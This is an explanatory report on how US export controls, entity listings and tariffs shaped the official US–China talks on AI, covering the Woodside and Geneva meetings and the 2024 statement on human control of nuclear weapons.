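# Trade restrictions and the official US–China talks on artificial intelligence, 2024–2026

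## Export controls, entity listings and tariffs before the talks began

The United States and China held their first official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva on 14 May 2024. No second round followed, and AI returned to the official agenda only in 2026, through the two countries' trade negotiations. Trade restrictions had complicated the subject from the start. Since October 2022 the US government had been cutting Chinese buyers off from the most powerful chips used to train and run AI systems, and the Chinese government regarded the rules as an attempt to hold China back.

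An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technology to a given country or buyer, and the government often refuses. An entity listing applies this requirement to exports to a named organisation. A tariff is a tax on imports. The United States and China each have their own version of all three measures, which together make up the trade restrictions between them.

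### Controls on chips and chipmaking tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It keeps a list of goods that have both civilian and military uses, and each entry sets technical limits and names the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat applications. For the most advanced chips bound for China, it applies a "presumption of denial", which makes refusal the default. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that BIS clarified in 2023 that the presumption still allows case-by-case approval. An administration can therefore reopen sales of a chip by issuing licences, without changing the rule.

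The founding rule is *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 7 October 2022. It created new entries for high-performance chips and the computers that contain them, and required a licence to send either to China. The rule also covers a chip made in a foreign factory if the chip is the direct product of certain American software or technology and the seller knows it is going to China. BIS expected the new chip and computer entries to add about 1,600 licence applications a year.

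The same rule also covered chipmaking equipment. BIS wrote that the ability to produce advanced chips within China would itself run against American interests. Exporters now needed a licence for specified chipmaking equipment, and for any regulated item, however ordinary, that they knew would help to make advanced chips at a plant in China. American citizens and residents needed a licence to support such work, even when it involved no American goods. BIS reviewed applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries, instead of applying the presumption of denial that other plants faced.

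A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the controls to more types of equipment, and Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls with US ones. American toolmakers lost business. According to the Congressional Research Service, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.4 billion in 2023, excluding sales through third countries.

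The chip controls mainly affected Nvidia, the American designer of the processors that most AI developers use. The 2022 rule covered its A100 and H100 because it restricted chips that could both calculate fast and exchange data fast with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the speed of the chip-to-chip link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which put the chips outside the rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model. BIS concluded that chips just outside its limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it rewrote the test in October 2023.

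### Total processing performance and the 2023 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the question of how well chips connect and rested on a measure of computing power called total processing performance, or TPP. The formal definition is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI systems consist largely of such steps. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers by convention count each of these steps as two operations. Their published figures therefore already include it, and in practice anyone can work out a chip's TPP by taking the advertised trillions of operations per second and multiplying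 by the bit length.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so a speed means little without its bit length. Multiplying the two makes speeds at different lengths comparable. In the agency's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800, the main limit. If a chip gives different results at different lengths, the highest product counts.

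Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 per cent over the limit. The A800 was restricted too, because its slower link no longer exempted it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the products Nvidia could no longer sell to Chinese customers without a licence.

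Nvidia then prepared another chip for China, the H20. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists its speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, a little under half the limit.

The figure is close to half by design, because BIS had set a second, lower tier beginning at 2,400. BIS had also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the area of logic circuits made with advanced manufacturing processes. Without it, a buyer could have avoided the TPP limit by buying a larger number of small chips and joining them together. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures combine as follows.

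| TPP and performance density | What an exporter to China needs |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object; no use of this route for military buyers |
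| Anything lower | No licence or notice under these limits |

A table in 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* lists the H20's performance density as 2.9, below the second-tier threshold of 3.2. Its total processing performance of 2,368 was also below that tier's threshold of 2,400, so the chip fell outside the tier on both measures.

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates but not its memory, so a chip that scores low on this official measure may still be one that Chinese companies badly want. This mattered a great deal for the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of fast memory and can move 4 terabytes of data per second in and out of it. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as an H100 with fewer computing cores, suited to inference, which is the work of running an AI model after training.

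The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, though generally with a presumption of approval there, and to any buyer headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent company there, wherever the chips were going. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China.

### The Entity List

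The Entity List restricts exports according to the customer, whereas chip controls depend on the product. BIS uses the list to name foreign organisations when there is "reasonable cause to believe" that they are, or may become, involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone supplying them with goods under US jurisdiction faces additional licence requirements, sometimes for every such item.

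A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. Under BIS procedure, adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous one, so a single department can keep a Chinese company on the list even if the others would remove it.

The first Trump administration made the Entity List its main tool against Chinese technology companies, above all Huawei, the telecommunications and chip company. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology or equipment. The October 2022 rule applied similar controls to 28 organisations already on the list. They included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, seven national supercomputing centres and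 the National University of Defense Technology. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts use American technology but are made elsewhere, so controlling only shipments from the United States would have achieved little.

Companies can reorganise to avoid the restrictions, however, because an entity listing binds only the named organisation and its named subsidiaries. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and that Honor, which BIS did not list, then resumed business with American suppliers. A listing also does not always stop trade with the listed organisation itself. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly approved over $100 billion of exports to Huawei and to SMIC, a large Chinese chip manufacturer that was also on the list.

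### Tariffs since 2018

Tariffs, unlike export controls, apply to Chinese goods entering the United States. The American importer pays the tax at the border, and American buyers and Chinese producers share the cost. Tariffs barely affect the sale of Nvidia chips to China, but they are part of the history of the AI talks because they influenced how tense the wider relationship was, and because from 2025 the two governments also bargained about chips in their tariff negotiations.

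The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2025) traces the main series of US tariffs on Chinese goods to an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. The US Trade Representative found in 2018, among other things, that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology and stole trade secrets by hacking. The United States then put tariffs of 7.5 to 25 per cent on about $370 billion of Chinese imports, and China responded with tariffs on $110 billion of American trade. Also in 2018, the United States imposed separate tariffs on steel and aluminium from China and most other countries.

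The Phase One deal, a partial settlement reached in 2020, left most of the tariffs in place. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it had in 2017, and fell short by 60 per cent. By 2023 the average American tariff on Chinese goods was about 19 per cent, up from 2.7 per cent in 2017. China's average tariff on American goods rose from about 8 per cent to about 21 per cent over the same period.

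The Biden administration kept the Section 301 tariffs and then raised some of them. Mondaq's *Biden Administration Seeks to Increase Section 301 Duties on Imports from China* dates the announcement of the increases to 14 May 2024, the day of the Geneva meeting, and values the affected goods at $18 billion. Fenwick's *Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Merchandise Are Here to Stay* lists new rates of 100 per cent for electric vehicles in 2024 and 50 per cent for semiconductors in 2025. The old rates stayed in place for all other goods under Section 301.

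### Security measure or containment

The United States justifies the chip controls on military grounds. In 2022 BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, improve autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, refine the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveil its own citizens. The 2023 rule put more weight on AI. BIS singled out large "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, because they might help in designing weapons of mass destruction or carrying out cyberattacks. Some of the same dangers would later be natural topics for a dialogue on AI safety, which Washington proposed while trying to keep China from obtaining the means to build advanced AI.

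Beijing argues that rules this broad cannot be about weapons. American officials often described their approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few sensitive technologies. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese government thinks the approach covers far too many technologies.

This claim has some merit. The controls apply to the whole country, so a hospital or a video company in China faces the same limits on top-tier chips as a missile laboratory. American descriptions of the controls' purpose also go beyond military concerns. The Congressional Research Service says that US actions have sought to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington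 think tank CSIS, lists as the first aim to "choke off China's access to the future of AI".

BIS made the controls this broad because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state removes barriers between commercial research and the defence industry. A seller often cannot tell where a chip will end up, and older controls, which applied only when the seller knew of a military use, had become much less effective. If that account of China is right, a nationwide control is about the only kind that could serve the security aim, although it would also slow China's civilian economy. The disagreement is therefore partly about how readily commercial computing power reaches the Chinese military, and partly about whether that risk justifies the harm to everyone else in the country. Neither government had an obvious way to concede the point in a meeting about AI safety.

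### China's own instruments

China buys far less from the United States than it sells there, so it has fewer imports on which to raise tariffs. But it dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need, and it can withhold them through export controls run by its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM).

On 3 July 2023, nine months after the first American chip rule, MOFCOM announced that exporters would need permission to ship gallium, germanium and related products from 1 August. Both metals are used in semiconductors (Zhong and Ma, *Export curbs imposed on gallium and germanium*, China Daily, 2023). The stated purpose was to safeguard national security and interests, according to the International Energy Agency's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium* (2025). Washington defends its own controls on much the same ground.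 The Congressional Research Service lists the measure among those China has used to retaliate against American export controls and press for their removal. The timing fits that reading but does not prove it.

China has a stronger bargaining position in rare earths, a group of metals essential to powerful magnets, because it does about 90 per cent of the world's processing. It imposed export controls on some of them during the tariff dispute of April 2025. Later that year, the United States made a concession on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets.

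MOFCOM also keeps a partial counterpart to the Entity List, called the unreliable entity list. It names foreign companies that China may bar from trading with it or investing in it. The American list restricts what a foreign organisation may receive, while the Chinese one can stop a company from selling in China. The Congressional Research Service records that China added American companies to its list during the 2025 dispute.

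China can also use competition law, a less visible instrument. Its market regulator must often approve large international mergers and can attach conditions. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, the regulator required it to let Chinese customers purchase a year's supply of its processors. The regulator may also require semiconductor companies to treat Chinese and other buyers equally. In 2022, American law forbade Nvidia to sell its best chips to those Chinese customers without a licence, so its obligations in China were in tension with those at home. In 2025, the regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the 2020 terms.

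### The Woodside meeting

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Nearly everything known about that agreement comes from what Biden told reporters afterwards and from the two readouts, the summaries of the closed meeting that each government published. Each side chose what to include, so the readouts are good evidence of what it wanted the public to know but poor evidence of how long or how seriously the leaders discussed a subject.

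According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders agreed that their governments should hold talks on making AI safer and on dealing with "the risks of advanced AI systems". That evening, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), Biden similarly promised to "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues". He listed AI third among the day's results, after cooperation against fentanyl and the return of direct military contacts.

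*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms the talks but places them under "dialogue and cooperation". In the ministry's account, Xi named AI and climate change as fields of common interest, and called for the two countries to cooperate on AI and on science and technology generally. A government that expects cooperation on AI has reason to raise the restrictions on which chips it may buy, which a government expecting to discuss safety could treat as a separate matter. The two readouts left open whether the talks would cover chips, and gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

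Export controls came up at Woodside too. According to the White House, Biden told Xi that the United States would keep its advanced technologies from being used against its security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment". The White House readout also lists export control enforcement among the subjects for continuing working-level consultations, separately from AI. Neither government publicly made the AI talks conditional on any change to the controls.

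Xi's objection appears only in the Chinese text. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that American export controls, investment screening and unilateral sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". He called stifling China's technological progress "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development" and said outside forces would not stop that development. He asked Biden to take tangible steps to lift the sanctions. The tighter chip rule took effect on schedule two days later, on 17 November.

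## The Geneva meeting of May 2024 and China's objections

The first meeting took place six months after the Woodside agreement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reviewed progress on AI safety with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in January 2024. In April, Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed in Beijing to hold the first formal talks, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report from the eve of the meeting, *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

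American officials gave no sign that talking about AI would loosen the chip controls. After the Bangkok talks, one official told reporters on a White House (2024) press call that such channels "do not indicate a change in approach on the PRC" (People's Republic of China). At about the same time, Sullivan announced that another round of export restrictions was coming. The South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues* quotes him as saying that the world should expect further rounds "as the technology evolves".

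### What Washington ruled out in advance

On Friday 10 May, four days before the meeting, National Security Council officials briefed reporters by telephone on condition of anonymity. They wanted the meeting to cover risk and safety, mainly in advanced AI systems. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) reported that they also planned to explain how Washington was handling those risks at home, through voluntary commitments by leading companies and mandatory safety tests. They expected no joint statement and no concrete results ("deliverables"), and they ruled out technical collaboration and joint research.

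Export controls were not open to bargaining. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quotes a senior official as saying that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". The official added that it was still "worth opening a channel for communication on these issues", which could mean only the risks of AI or could also include the controls. The Chinese delegation could therefore complain about the controls in Geneva, but it had been told publicly that this would not change them.

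The officials were vaguer about nuclear weapons. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans would decide to use them. When reporters asked whether Washington would give this subject priority, an official answered that the delegation expected to discuss "the full range of risks" but would not prejudge the specifics, according to Martina and Hunnicutt. Another official said in Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) that Chinese interference in elections was not on the formal agenda but might come up.

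The officials also planned to raise the complaint that China was rapidly putting AI to civilian, military and national security uses, often in ways that they said undermined the security of the United States and its allies. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* quotes one of them as saying "we've of course taken targeted actions to address those risks". The official was probably referring to export controls. If so, Washington saw the controls as part of its response to the risks it wanted to discuss, but it was unwilling to negotiate over them.

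Beijing held no comparable briefing, but on 13 May its foreign ministry announced an agenda that it said both governments had agreed on. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item was broad enough to cover almost any grievance, including chips. The White House (2024) announcement of the same day covered only how the two governments understood and tried to deal with the risks of advanced systems.

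### The delegations and their aims

The American delegation was led by Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for new and sensitive technologies. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led for China. American officials had told Axios and other outlets to expect a Chinese delegation led jointly by the foreign ministry and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. The planning agency did attend, but the Chinese readout lists only Yang as the Chinese chair.

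The two governments' lists of participants agree:

| United States | China |
|---|---|
| White House (National Security Council) | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Department of State | Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Department of Commerce | National Development and Reform Commission |
| | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| | Cyberspace Administration of China |
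| | Ministry of Science and Technology |

The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, attended, but this does not show that anyone discussed export controls in detail, because the department also includes the standards institute that led the government's work on testing AI. MOFCOM, the Chinese commerce ministry, appears on neither government's list. A Chinese delegation expecting to bargain over trade restrictions would probably have included it. Both defence ministries are also missing, and China-US Focus suggested that later rounds might include defence officials and more senior people generally.

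The talks lasted seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). The newspaper also reported that both delegations stressed their shared wish to prevent catastrophes such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Neither side's readout mentions nuclear weapons.

Each government's aims are harder to establish, particularly China's, for which the evidence comes mostly from outside analysts. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) cites a note by the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank. The institute expected the Americans to concentrate on managing the most powerful and risky models, while Beijing would rather talk about developing AI together. Washington had already refused that. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told Han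 that China still had reason to attend because it could gain insight and influence through international discussions and present itself as a responsible power ready to lead on global rules.

The United States also had motives beyond the risks themselves. One US official told reporters that other countries would listen more readily to Washington's ideas about safe AI if they saw it dealing seriously with China. Both governments were also addressing countries outside the talks, which may have influenced what they published afterwards.

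### The two readouts

Both governments published their accounts on 15 May. The White House (2024) issued the American readout as a statement by Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson. Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on its social media account, and the website Geopolitechs translated it in full. China's central government also carried an English version from CGTN, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on its website.

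| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | AI safety and risk management | Risks of AI, global governance and other issues of concern |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair, with people put first |
| Economic side | Benefits for sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Ways to promote economic and social development through AI |
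| International rules | More work towards a global consensus on safe AI | The United Nations as "main channel", and a framework with broad consensus |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on China in the field of AI |
| Afterwards | Open lines of communication, as part of managing competition | Both sides' commitment to carrying out what the presidents had agreed |

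The White House statement did not mention any Chinese protest, and the Chinese ministry's account did not mention the American charge of misuse. As with the Woodside readouts, each text shows what its own government wanted the public to know, and neither includes the other side's reply.

*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Watson did not explain what she meant by misuse. The best guide is the 10 May briefing, where officials spoke of military and national security uses as well as civilian ones. Keaten and Chan describe China's surveillance system, which uses AI, as one of the most intrusive in the world, but they do not report that anyone raised it in Geneva. The word "including" implies that Washington had other culprits in mind, but Watson did not name them.

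English versions of the Chinese protest differ in strength. Geopolitechs gives it as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure", while the Chinese government's website gives it as a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression". The state-run Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) uses "restrictions and suppression". "Pressure" could describe ordinary competition, but in the other two versions China accuses the United States of holding it down, which is closer to what Xi had said at Woodside. In every version, the complaint covers only AI. The ministry did not list the measures it objected to or ask the United States to remove any of them.

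The two governments disagreed less sharply over the call for the UN to be the main channel. Two months earlier China had co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on AI, along with more than 120 other countries, so both governments accepted some role for the UN but disagreed about how much of the work should go through it. The United States was also building support in smaller settings, such as the AI safety summits that began in Britain in November 2023, and through a declaration on responsible military use of AI that China had not joined. Keaten and Chan observe that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. Chinese officials could also expect more sympathy at the UN over technology restrictions than in a bilateral meeting with the government that had imposed them, although the readout does not connect the two subjects.

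### What the meeting produced

The two sides agreed only that AI brings both opportunities and risks and that they remained committed to what Biden and Xi had agreed, and both points appear only in the Chinese text. Geopolitechs described this as very limited consensus with "no agreement or material outcome". The governments issued no joint statement, set up no working group and set no date for another meeting. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University counts Geneva as the last official dialogue on AI for more than two years.

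The Chinese protest should not be blamed for this thin result, since the Americans had announced four days earlier that they were not seeking a result. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, judged that both countries had set modest goals and that the meeting's value was as a precedent. In Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024), Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies argued much the same, calling the talks constructive simply because they opened a channel on a subject that would need cooperation for years. By that standard, their success depended on whether the two governments used the channel again.

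### The trade measures of April and May 2024

The delegations met in the middle of a busy few weeks for American trade policy.

| Date in 2024 | Measure | Subject or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Six organisations in China added to the Entity List, with five in Russia and the United Arab Emirates | China's military modernisation, drone parts and support for Russia's military |
| 17 April | Biden's call to triple tariffs on Chinese steel and aluminium, and an investigation of Chinese shipbuilding | Unfair trade practices |
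| 7 May | Revocation of licences to supply Huawei, including those of Intel and Qualcomm | Chips for laptops and handsets |
| 8 May | Press report of possible export limits on advanced AI models, and a bill in the House of Representatives to authorise such limits | Closed-source models, and AI systems more generally |
| 9 May | 37 Chinese organisations added to the Entity List | Quantum technology, the 2023 balloon flight and military drones |
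| 14 May | Tariff increases on $18 billion of Chinese goods | Unfair trade practices |

In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 11 Entities to the Entity List* (2024) linked several of the listed organisations to a network buying parts for Iranian-designed drones of the kind Russia was using in Ukraine. Six days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Protect U.S. Steel and Shipbuilding Industry* (2024) began the series of tariff measures that culminated on the day of the Geneva meeting.

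The Huawei decision ended some of the trade that Washington had licensed despite the company's entity listing. Suppliers had been allowed to sell parts for 4G phone networks, for example, but not for 5G (Clarke, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*). On 7 May the department told some suppliers that their licences had ended with immediate effect (Alper, Potkin and Shepardson, *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei*, 2024). Intel and Qualcomm confirmed this in filings to the US securities regulator. The department named no companies, but said in a statement that it continually reassessed its controls as threats and technology changed (SiliconANGLE, *US revokes export licenses that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips*, 2024).

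Two days later, on 9 May, a larger set of listings by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect, though the government's official journal did not print it until 14 May. *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) named 37 organisations, 22 of them for seeking American goods for China's quantum technology, a field with military applications. These 22 included the University of Science and Technology of China and several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BIS listed another 11 over the high-altitude balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, and four for obtaining or seeking drone parts for Chinese military bodies. It applied a presumption of denial and did not give AI as a reason for any of the listings.

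The plan for AI models was closest to the subject of the talks but also the least certain. Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (2024) reported on 8 May, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department was considering limits on the export of closed-source models, whose developers keep the software and training data secret. The proposal would have extended controls from the chips used to make AI to the finished systems. On the same day, a bipartisan group of House members presented a bill to let the department restrict exports of AI systems and stop Americans from working with foreigners on systems that might threaten US security.

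On 14 May the White House (2024) announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods ranging from batteries and solar cells to port cranes and syringes. In its fact sheet it complained of forced technology transfer, stolen intellectual property and subsidised overproduction. The increases also covered semiconductors, but the administration was worried about older, "legacy" chips, which are used in cars, household appliances and medical devices. It predicted that China would account for almost half of the world's new capacity for some of these chips within three to five years. The tariff was meant to keep Chinese chips from displacing American production and did not affect China's access to Nvidia's processors.

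### How far the measures explain the tone

China would very probably have protested in Geneva even without these measures, including the tariffs announced on the day of the meeting. Xi had made the same complaint at Woodside six months earlier, before any of them existed, and the controls he objected to then were still in force.

The wording also narrows the possibilities, because restrictions "in the field of AI" would cover the chip controls and the reported plan for models but would not naturally extend to steel, syringes or the balloon. Chinese commentary after the meeting had the same focus. *Global Times* set the protest beside the plan for AI models and American restrictions on key AI technologies. Zhu Rongsheng, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, told Xu and Yang, writing in the state-run *China Daily*, that American containment over AI had made the dialogue harder. The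 two reporters cited the House bill, the chip rules and proposed limits on cloud computing as examples. Neither article mentions the tariffs. State-run newspapers choose what to emphasise, so this is evidence of how Beijing wanted the protest to be understood rather than of what the delegation felt. RSIS, which has no such ties to Beijing, also thought the protest "clearly" referred to the Commerce Department's export controls on AI technology.

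The Huawei revocations and the new listings may still have added some irritation. Both came within a week of the meeting, and Chinese officials would almost certainly have noticed that the Commerce Department, which revoked the licences, was also sending people to Geneva. But there is no sign that Washington timed any of these steps around the talks. The tariffs followed a long review by the US Trade Representative, and the revocations and listings were routine Commerce Department business. Washington seems to have let each part of its China policy run on its own schedule, as officials had promised in January.

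The tone was not especially harsh either. "Candid" is diplomatic language for open disagreement, but both governments also used "constructive", and the Chinese ministry added "professional". The sharpest sentence on the American side was about misuse of AI, which officials had announced on 10 May that they would raise, and was not a response to the trade measures.

### A routine formula or a condition for progress

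Chinese diplomats object to American export controls at most high-level meetings, so the Geneva protest may well have been routine. It takes up one sentence near the end of the readout, between a statement that the ministry is willing to strengthen communication and coordination with other countries, including the United States, and a renewed commitment to what the presidents had agreed. It includes no threat. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told *Global Times* that he expected no change from American hardliners, but that China still hoped to cooperate. Karman Lucero was more dismissive of both sides' efforts, writing for Project Syndicate that August that the meeting showed the two countries would keep paying "lip service to dialogue" despite their rivalry.

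China's attendance also suggests that it had not made relief from US export controls a condition for talking. Its officials travelled to Geneva a week after the United States revoked licences for sales to Huawei, and after the Americans had publicly refused to negotiate over the controls.

It could still have been a condition for progress. Scott Singer, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, takes roughly this view in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts "who were motivated to lift export controls". He also writes that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, which would have loosened chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. If Chinese officials did want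 such an exchange, the sentence in their readout reflected a real demand.

However, Singer was writing two years later and does not name his source for what the Chinese delegates wanted. He leaves unclear who proposed the deal, if anyone formally did, and whether it came up in Geneva. MOFCOM's absence also fits poorly with a delegation sent to win trade concessions, though foreign ministry officials could have been exploring the possibility on behalf of others.

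RSIS takes a position between these two. It treats the controls as one of several "derailers" that could disrupt later rounds, because two governments cannot fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of their relationship. On this view, the controls could disrupt the talks even if Beijing had not set any condition. Resentment over chips would make Chinese officials less willing to work on American priorities, and each new restriction would give them another reason to postpone the next meeting.

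The evidence from May 2024 fits this reading best, but it cannot rule out the stronger one, that China made relief from the chip controls a condition of agreement on AI. The Americans had not asked China to agree to anything in Geneva, so China had no agreement to withhold and such a condition would not have shown. China did not require relief for every agreement on AI, however. In November 2024, with the controls still in place, Xi joined Biden in affirming that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

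## From Geneva to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons, June to November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both affirmed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must remain under "human control", which China had never done before. American officials had been asking for a statement of this kind since before the Geneva meeting. In Lima, Xi also attacked American technology restrictions, and Biden defended them. Neither government announced any change to its trade policy in return for the nuclear statement.

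### The American request

In nuclear command, an AI system could search radar and satellite data for signs of an attack, recommend a response or, in the extreme case, order a launch without anyone's approval. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a nearly automatic launch system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", that can fire long-range missiles if the country's leaders are dead. It reportedly remains in use (The Washington Times, 2024).

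In 2022 the United States pledged to always keep a "human in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons, meaning that a person must take part in the decision. On the day of the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that China's military had made no such pledge. He said such a pledge "seems a low bar to clear for agreement on military AI", as quoted in Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024).

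Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports that Sullivan had suggested the nuclear powers could begin with something basic, such as notifying one another of missile tests, and then move on to limits on AI. One possible limit was requiring a human in the loop for "command, control and deployment". This was broader than the eventual statement, because nuclear command and control includes warning and communications as well as the final decision to use the weapons.

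In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American position by declaring that AI would never control their nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* quotes him as calling such a declaration "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour".

The Americans may have pressed China in Geneva on human control of nuclear weapons, but this is less certain than some reporting suggests. On 24 June Tarun Chhabra, who had jointly led the American delegation, discussed the talks at a public event in Washington. He said that autonomous systems should not get near a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that American allies widely agreed (Council on Foreign Relations, *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*, transcript, 2024). When the moderator asked whether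 China did too, he answered, "Not agreed by China to date." The Washington Times reported that China had rejected limits during the Geneva talks, but Chhabra avoided describing private discussions and did not say when or where China had declined. His remarks show only that China had not accepted the principle by late June.

Chhabra also gave a rare description of the wider disagreement. He said Chinese officials sometimes told the Americans that the West was in a position to worry about risk while China concentrated on putting AI to use. He saw little overlap so far in what experts from the two countries considered the main risks. A short principle about nuclear weapons therefore had an advantage over proposals on advanced AI models, because the two governments could accept it without first agreeing on how capable the models would become or how to test them.

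Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was a little more hopeful at the same event. The Washington Times quotes him as saying that China was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit the growth of its nuclear arsenal, but might talk about other nuclear issues, including AI.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments found it easier to support each other's general statements on civilian AI. China had co-sponsored the American-led General Assembly resolution in March. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries to build and use AI. Lederer (2024) says the resolution's main request was for wealthy countries to close the widening gap with poorer ones.

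*UNGA adopts proposal by China on AI* (Zhang, 2024) quotes the Chinese resolution's call for "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment". China considers American export controls on chips unfair and discriminatory, so its diplomats could cite this language against them. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the resolution also encouraged countries and others to reduce technology barriers, but did not address military uses.

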